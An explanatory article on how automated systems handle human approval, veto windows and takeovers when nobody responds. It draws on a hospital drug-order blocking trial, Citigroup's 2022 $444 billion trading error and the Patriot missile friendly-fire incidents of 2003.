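# Human veto and override of automated decisions: machines that wait for approval and machines that take over when nobody responds

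## Two designs and what each does when nobody answers

Human veto and override let people stop, permit or reverse what an automated system does. Some version of them exists in hospital software that handles doctors' orders, air defence, robotaxis, trains, aircraft, AI programs that write code and nuclear weapons. Strictly, an override is a human act that cancels or reverses what a machine is doing or has decided. People are sometimes late, distracted, asleep or dead, so designers also have to decide in advance what the system does when nobody answers in time. This setting, the system's default on silence, separates two basic designs, with a third arrangement between them.

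A hold-for-approval design delays an action until an authorised person, the approver, consents to it. If the approver never answers, the action does not happen. For example, an office payment system might not send a large transfer until a second employee signs it off.

In a takeover design, a person has the task, and the device takes control if that person does not act in time. Many spacecraft use a simple version, a timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives from the ground. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft puts itself into a protective mode.

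Between them sits the veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. A computer that will restart in sixty seconds unless the user clicks "cancel" has one. Silence means yes. Veto windows and takeovers are easy to confuse, because in both the machine acts when the person does nothing. The difference lies in whose task it was. After a veto window closes, the machine carries out its own plan, and the designer has counted silence as consent. In a takeover the machine replaces a person who was supposed to be in charge, and the designer has counted silence as a sign that nobody is. (The rare labels "interdictive device" and "cooptive device" mean a hold and a takeover respectively; the plain terms are easier to follow.)

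Whether any of these defaults is cautious depends on the system it controls. Since 1982 every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States has had a lever that the user must keep squeezing, and the blades must stop within three seconds of release. This works because a stopped mower is in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm while it waits. An aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air. The same kind of spring-loaded switch can also complete a circuit when released, so that a bomb goes off when the person holding it lets go, an arrangement engineers call fail-deadly.

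### The ladder and the loop

Such systems are usually described by their degree of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels, from level one, where the human does everything, to level ten, where the computer acts alone and ignores the human. In the wording that later became standard, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. A hold is therefore level five and a veto window level six. A takeover doesn't fit a single level, because the person works near the bottom of the scale until the device triggers, and control then jumps to level seven or higher, where the machine acts and at most informs the person afterwards.

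The ladder makes a hold and a veto window look similar, with slightly less human control in the veto window. Sharkey (2018), *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, by a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, also puts them next to each other. It lists five levels, from a human who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that attacks without human involvement. At level three a human must approve the program's target, and at level four the human has restricted time to veto it. The two can give the same result when the operator is alert and quick, but if the operator does not respond, the level-four weapon fires and the level-three weapon does not.

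Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguished the two designs more sharply by treating the machine as a subordinate with delegated authority. Under "Approval", the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts a plan. Under "Override", it proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, perhaps after an agreed lag. Miller warned that the lag does not guarantee that a person can intervene in time, and that a late intervention may itself destabilise the system. The scheme also allows one machine to hold different authority over different parts of a job. A drone might need approval to take off, have full authority to fly to its target, and be allowed only to recommend how to photograph it, so a single label such as "level five" would be wrong for most of the flight.

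Public debate mostly uses looser terms based on "the loop", the cycle by which a decision gets made and carried out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the common definitions for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A robot with a human out of the loop needs no human input. Roughly, a hold puts the person in the loop and a veto window puts the person on it. Human Rights Watch recognized that the "on the loop" label could overstate human control, and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

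Others use the same terms differently. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose definition appears in *The Law of Stop* (2026), place a human in the loop if she "has the ability to intervene in an individual decision". By that definition, an operator with ten seconds to veto is also in the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the phrase is too flawed to keep, at least for the US Defense Department. *The End of the Loop* (2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the process in question includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human has to contribute. Classifying systems by what they do when nobody answers doesn't solve this second problem, since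 an approver can click "yes" without looking. But an engineer can at least check what a system does by letting the timer run out and watching.

### What a hold is worth

A hold catches some harmful actions. It also blocks some good ones and makes all of them wait. To compare these, let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. The approver blocks a share d of the harmful actions and, by mistake, a share f of the good ones. A good action brings a benefit B. W is the cost of waiting, averaged over every action, and it includes the approver's time. Compared with letting the machine act unchecked, a hold pays when

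p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + W

The left side is the average loss that the approver prevents. The right side is the average benefit lost through wrong refusals, plus the loss caused by waiting.

Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful and costs 10,000, in dollars or any other common unit. A good action brings 100, and the approver wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. An approver who catches half of the harmful actions saves an average of 50 per action. Wrong refusals reduce that by 0.99 × 0.02 × 100, or about 2, so the hold is worthwhile if waiting costs less than about 48 per action. If the approver catches only a tenth of the harmful actions, the saving is 10 and the limit falls to about 8. A wait that costs 20 would therefore be worthwhile in the first case but not the second, even if both offices used the same software and procedure. If the approver catches only 2% of harmful actions (d =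 2%), good and harmful actions are blocked at the same rate, as they would be at random, and the hold saves almost nothing to offset the cost of waiting.

A more reliable machine also shrinks the allowance for waiting. If p falls to 0.1% and the approver still catches half the errors, the allowance falls to about 3. This is consistent with Ivanov (2023), who concludes in *Automated decision-making* that leaving humans out suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a wrong one does little harm, while complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical stakes need a person in or on the loop. Under the formula, rare errors are not enough by themselves to justify dropping the approver, because if p falls tenfold while L rises tenfold, the saving is unchanged.

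So far the approver has always answered. If some requests expire unanswered, a hold blocks all of them, good and bad, while a veto window lets them all through. Blocking is better when p·L, the average loss from an unchecked action, exceeds (1 − p)·B, the average gain. In the example, the average loss is 100 and the average gain is 99, so the default hardly matters. If L is 100,000, the average loss rises to 1,000 and blocking is much better. If L is 1,000, the average loss is only 10, and letting the requests through is better because a hold would mostly block good work.

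### Why the approver catches less than expected

Much of the argument about human oversight is about the size of d. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human intervention can protect people only if those intervening have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. If any of these is missing, d falls, even if someone is formally in charge. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that weapons allow at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Below that, ARI would presume human judgment unreliable in many settings. Such a minimum deliberately raises W to keep d from falling too far, though five seconds would not help much if the operator's screen showed too little.

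An approver who has the information, time and means to stop a bad action can still approve it without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias, which Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define as over-reliance on automated recommendations. Expertise does not remove it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, regardless of their experience.

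*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, suggests that training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove automation bias either. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

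That trial does not measure d. Half of the advice in the affected group was wrong, compared with one in a hundred in the worked example, and it is hard to say whether this made errors easier or harder to catch. Physicians who meet an error in every second case have more chances to become suspicious, while an approver who has seen ninety-nine good proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests, probably makes the approver even less likely to notice an error. I think real approvers of rare errors do no better than these physicians did, but no trial here settles the question.

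Better information on the screen seems to help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numeric rating with a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers computed the ratings using three other language models, so machines took over part of the physician's checking. That may be worthwhile, but it makes the approver depend on the ratings.

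EDPS notes that an operator may see a problem and still not overrule the system, for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Durham police in England used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. In the formula, d is then close to zero, but W remains.

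### What a takeover is worth

A takeover device makes the opposite bet, that at some moments the machine is more likely to act well than the person. Let q be the chance, at the point where the device would step in, that the human would not have acted in time. Let s be the chance that the takeover succeeds, L the loss it is there to prevent, and c the harm done by a needless takeover. The device pays when

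q·s·L > (1 − q)·c

With a loss of 10,000 again and a takeover that works four times in five, the left side is 80 when q is 1%, and the most acceptable harm from a needless takeover is about 81. When q is 0.1%, the limit is about 8. A sudden stop that does 50 worth of harm on average would therefore be acceptable if q is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

Engineers use the term "nuisance activation" for a takeover or block that happens while the human is acting properly. Besides causing a jolt, these activations annoy people, and people disable devices that annoy them. Motorboats have a cord that ties the driver to a cut-off switch, so that the engine stops if the driver goes overboard. Some drivers find the cord inconvenient and fasten it to the boat instead, which makes s zero for them, and people have died as a result.

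The designer can change q and s by moving the trigger. A later trigger raises q, because most of the people who were going to act have already done so and those who remain are more likely to need help. It also lowers s, because less time and space remain for the rescue. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, found a similar problem with human supervisors. They gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of incidents from a planned air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and the controller would step in only for exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify because it reduced airspace capacity, and it also added to the controllers' workload. Stepping in late meant taking over in the middle of a situation that might already be getting worse. Software that flagged the exceptions only moved the choice into a fixed threshold,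 which Dekker and Woods found is typically too early or too late.

Both inequalities have a precedent in Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which gives an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The inequalities here use nearly the same quantities, since an approver's miss rate is 1 − d and the false-alarm rate is f.

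All of this assumes that someone knows the quantities. W is fairly easy to measure. To estimate d, an organisation has to find the harmful actions that its approvers let through, and some are never discovered. Estimating q is even harder, because once the device has taken over, nobody can observe what the person would have done a second later. A hospital that logs every order can learn some of these numbers by experiment, but there is almost no record from which to estimate them for a nuclear launch.

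## Orders blocked until someone agrees: a hospital trial and a bank's trading error

An experiment in two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 tested software that held a doctor's drug order when it flagged a problem. Banks put similar software between their traders and the stock exchanges. In May 2022, Citigroup's software let through part of a mistaken $444 billion order in London.

Blocks on actions started by a human differ in who can lift them. The person who started the action can dismiss a soft stop, usually with a click, so a soft stop relies on the judgment of someone who may have just made a mistake. Only someone else can lift a hard stop, and some hard stops can't be lifted at all.

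### A drug order that needed a phone call

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania used to phone any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that replaced the phone call with a block on the order for half of the clinicians. The *Archives of Internal Medicine* published the trial in full in 2010.

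The researchers assigned 985 clinicians to the block and 986 to the usual phone call. Nearly all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. In the first group, the system blocked any order that would combine the drugs, and a pop-up explained that the hospital prohibited the combination except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacist or by typing that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly threatens people with weak immune systems. Typing this reason did not require a second person, and clinicians did it only seven times. The researchers called the block with these exceptions a "nearly hard stop".

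The alert changed behaviour a great deal. Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. Strom and Schinnar reported an adjusted reduction of 88% in the odds of reordering. The share of reorders was about half as high with the alert, at 43% compared with 86.5%. Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

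The ten-minute measure is rough, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed counts as a success. One who stopped the antibiotic, as the pop-up instructed, and then reordered warfarin would seem to count as a failure. This could matter because warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in the first group, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. The pop-up's wording also suited warfarin poorly, because it offered the pharmacy's help only to clinicians who wanted the antibiotic. Its only instruction for those who wanted warfarin was to discontinue the antibiotic first.

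The university's ethics board at first questioned the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought it might be wrong to leave the control group without it. The board eventually agreed, on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. They found four patients in the first group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board still stopped the trial in February 2007, about three weeks early. Penn Medicine reported that the hospitals kept the phone calls.

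The four patients were about one in thirteen of the 52 whose orders set off the alert. This gives some idea of the harm from waiting, but nobody counted the bleeds that the block prevented, so the early stop doesn't show that the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar thought it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The trial did show that a hold meant to last only as long as a phone call can last three days. Some of the lost warfarin treatment was inadvertent, and a blocked order is easy to forget because nothing further happens after the pop-up closes.

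### When the effort of asking is enough

A blocked blood test usually does much less harm. The Cleveland Clinic programmed its ordering system to refuse more than 1,200 kinds of laboratory test if someone had already ordered the same test for the patient that day. A doctor who still wanted the duplicate had to phone client services, give a name and a reason, and get a code that changed daily. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced by IVTeam, the block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders and saved $183,586 over two years, with no adverse effects reported.

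Doctors made 414 requests to lift the block, and client services granted every one, the lead researcher, Gary Procop, told Physician's Weekly. The cost formula counts only the orders an approver refuses, so it would give these approvers no value. It leaves out the orders that doctors dropped because they didn't bother to call. Many doctors did not read the alert, and the logs show that they tried several times to get past it on the screen before they realised they had to phone.

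In *Reducing duplicate testing*, Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) then compared this block, or "hard stop", with a "soft stop", an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time and saved the hospital $16.08 per alert, compared with 42.6% and $3.52 for the soft stop.

Making orders harder to place works as a filter only if people give up the right ones. Giving up a second blood test on the same day is nearly always right, but some patients need the warfarin, and a tired resident may drop a necessary order as readily as a needless one.

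Later reviews mostly favour hard stops but leave open how serious their drawbacks are. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 articles by Yale researchers. Three of the four studies that directly compared hard and soft stops found the hard ones more effective, but none compared how often each kind led to patient harm. Some users found ways round the blocks. In one study they avoided a note template because of its hard stops, and in another they seemed to enter false data to stay below the level that would trigger one.

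*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) covers prescribing alerts of all kinds, most of them interruptive. Prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies, but improvement was less common in the randomised trials (eight of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). Fewer than one in six of all the studies reported what happened to patients, so the gap in the Philadelphia trial is typical of the field.

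*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for soft medication alerts can exceed 90%, and warns that overriding can become a habit. Many overrides are correct, though. A study cited in Grissinger's *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (2015) judged 68% of drug-interaction alert overrides appropriate. Doctors can also override an alert and still take precautions, but in the same study, when they had appropriately overridden an alert and promised to monitor the patient, only 35.5% did so.

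### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. Two regulators each described what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

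One of the tools for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The system had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units field. At more than $7,600 a unit, this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that showed the wrong value. A data feed had failed, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

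At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings. One soft warning had a $100 million threshold for the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the basket's value "cannot be found". The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks, which no trader could override, still removed 58 orders worth $248 billion.

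A second box then showed that 291 orders were left, with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". This click is harder to blame on bad layout, since the box showed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended one. A shorter list of warnings might not have stopped someone who had just dismissed hundreds of them.

The orders went to the firm's algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, which rejected seven because of missing data and closed markets. It divided the other 284 into small slices to sell over the rest of the day. This in effect gave the trader time to veto the sales, although nobody had designed the system for that purpose. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a long position (one that gains when prices rise) of about $1.1 billion. The screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader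 cancelled everything at 09:10:30, just under 14 minutes after the selling began.

The FCA's figures show where the basket went:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Removed by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on arrival at CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended, and open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
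| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The table omits the soft warnings because they did not block anything. The firm sold 24 times as much as the trader intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA said the sales coincided with the fall, but did not say they caused it.

The monitoring staff did not catch the error either. CitiSmart sent their screens 284 notices of orders above $25 million, but those orders went ahead unless someone intervened. The desk that normally watched for these notices had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling the firm's trading desks to find the cause. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after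 the trader had cancelled. The same inattention did no damage with the 242 suspended orders, because they could not go ahead unless the monitoring staff released them.

### What the regulators found wrong

The pop-up mixed hard and soft warnings in one list, and traders could dismiss all the soft ones without scrolling. The FCA called it poorly designed, and the PRA found that traders could click through it "with ease".

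The FCA gave most weight to the London desk's lack of a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders. A limit based on how many of each company's shares normally change hands in a day would also have cancelled them, and the firm already applied one to orders that bypassed its algorithms. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each share order, but the FCA judged that too high to be effective.

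CitiSmart also suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, this control suspended only eight orders. Within two weeks, the firm put the trigger back to 5%, cut the limit on a single share order to $250 million and added the two missing limits.

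The PRA called the trader's typing mistake the immediate cause, but both regulators held the firm responsible for its controls. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

### Who should be able to lift a block

A $4 billion basket limit is about 69 times the size of the trade that the London trader intended. Even a crude limit like this can be worthwhile, because it would block hardly any proper orders from such a desk, and a wrongly blocked trader can explain the order to someone senior. No similar threshold separates justified from unjustified prescriptions of the two interacting drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals still received both, sometimes for good reason, as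 with some HIV patients. A block that nobody could lift would harm some of these patients, so somebody has to judge each case.

The person who placed an order can review it fastest but is the least reliable judge of it. At Citigroup, the trader had already looked at the wrong figure and believed it, so a warning that the same trader could dismiss was unlikely to change the trader's mind. European trading rules that the UK kept in its own law take the decision away from the trader. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm may submit an order its controls have blocked only if its risk management staff verify the order and a designated individual authorises it. The firm can do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

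Some systems that appear to involve a second person probably don't. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* (2025) describes software that grades drug warnings from 1 to 8. At level 8, the physician cannot submit the prescription. Level 6 requires "dual signing", but this seems to mean that the same physician confirms the prescription again, which would make it a soft stop with an extra confirmation.

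How much the second person needs to know depends on the action. For duplicate blood tests, the clinic needed only someone to answer the phone. For warfarin, the second person must be able to tell a necessary order from a dangerous one and be reachable at night. A hospital that cannot staff such a post may do better with a soft stop and a pharmacist who phones afterwards, even though that catches fewer errors.

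One could argue that an emergency exception would keep the safety of a hard stop without the harmful delays, because clinicians could skip the second person's approval when a patient can't wait. Locked drug cabinets on hospital wards are one way to test this. Many release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but a nurse can override this if waiting would harm the patient.

Staff in one children's emergency department often overrode the cabinets when there was no emergency and the override could have been avoided, according to a study summarised by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Grissinger analysed 583 reports of medication errors involving overrides in Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014, and 77% of them involved cabinets. The most common cabinet error was taking out a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. Intensive care and emergency units,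 where urgent need is most likely, made up less than a quarter of the care areas in the reports. Grissinger left out cases in which the override was clinically justified, so these figures don't show what share of all overrides were improper. Only two of the 583 errors harmed a patient.

Rare errors can still be fatal. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* describes a 2017 case in which a nurse using the override on an automated dispensing cabinet typed "VE" to find Versed, a sedative, but took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. The hospital classed such drugs as high-alert but had no specific precautions for removing them by override, according to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

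A narrow exception seems less open to abuse. The Philadelphia trial had one, which required clinicians to type a reason about pneumonia, and they used it only seven times in six months, which hardly suggests abuse. But it did not prevent the delays. The critically ill patient who missed the preventive antibiotic may well have qualified, since preventing that kind of pneumonia is a common reason to give the drug. An exception helps only if the clinician knows that the order is blocked and that the patient can't wait. For a patient who has gone three days without warfarin because nobody noticed, a better remedy, which the trial did not test, would be a second alarm sent to the pharmacist when a blocked order has had no answer for an hour or two.

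## Seconds to veto: the Patriot missile system in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose crew may have a minute, and sometimes only seconds, to decide whether to fire. A hospital, by comparison, can usually spare an hour to find someone who will release a blocked drug order. The crew can set Patriot to wait for their approval before firing (a hold) or to fire unless they stop it (a veto window). During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles hit two allied aircraft and killed all three people in them, and an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar.

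### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew works, and about eight launchers. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, describes how a battery engages a target. The radar detects an object and follows it, and the record of its movement is called a track. The control station identifies the track as unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a track is identified as hostile, the station's computer can send a launch command and then steer the missile towards the target. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, where an officer called the tactical director oversees them.

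The computer recognises an enemy missile by comparing the track's flight path and other features with stored criteria. One feature is the reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. The lack of a reply counts towards a hostile classification because enemy missiles don't reply, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment won't reply either.

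What the crew can do depends on the system's mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, which is a hold, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew has a veto window. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

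The automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Hawley argues that the Army then trusted the automatic mode too much, while cutting its crews' training and experience.

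Hawley warned of this in a 1992 paper and so has some stake in the argument, but official inquiries after 2003 reached similar conclusions.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. An identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

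The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributing factors. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic.

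Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. ARI, which cites this case as evidence for its proposed five-second minimum, says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. The British figure is more credible, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

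The crew probably had enough time to avoid the mistake, but they had little reason to use it. The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training paid little attention to false alarms, and slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) likewise note that simulators did not train operators for false targets. The crew also had no other information that clearly contradicted the screen. A US investigation found no negligence and led to no discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

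It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved it. Hawley blames the wider reliance on automatic mode, in which the crew would have had to intervene to stop the launch. Either way, the crew believed the symbol on the screen, so changing the default alone would probably not have saved the Tornado.

### The F/A-18

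After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before it fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, a person had to act before a launch was possible, and the battery would then fire automatically unless an operator vetoed it.

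On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier over central Iraq when Patriot falsely reported a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

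If this account is right, the commanders' safeguard failed because the same action prepared the launchers and released the hold. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate "fire" command would have let the director prepare the launchers without consenting to a launch.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident, and the command centre deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain in the summary how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile.

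A second report helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's error. Two batteries with the same software and the same kind of radar may well make the same mistake, so their agreement should count for less than it did here.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it concluded there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

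### The F-16

On 24 March, between the two fatal incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon another Patriot crew thought they had seen the day before. The missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. Neither Central Command's statement, as Fox News reported it, nor the public summary of the US inquiry mentions this, so it may not be true. If it is, nobody was at the screen to use the battery's veto window. Patriot did not fire in this case, and the harm came from a pilot who mistook its radar for an enemy's.

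### Few errors, but many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on two of them, or about one in 20,000. For a crew looking at a track that the computer has marked as a missile, the relevant figure is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft, which was two out of 11. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives this rate as 18% and calls it unacceptable. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very small chance of misclassifying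 each flight produced a large share of false targets.

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator control, which would need changes to the software, displays and training.

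Control also depends on what the operators know. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, an Army research team recommended that the Army reconsider both how much the system automates and how much expertise a crew needs. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added checks before launch. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and crews still made similar errors in tests when they met unfamiliar situations.

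After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from its own distant controllers. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such approval before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule in effect made Patriot unusable against them. Patriot launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the rule was never tested against one.

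### Approving every action or vetoing exceptions

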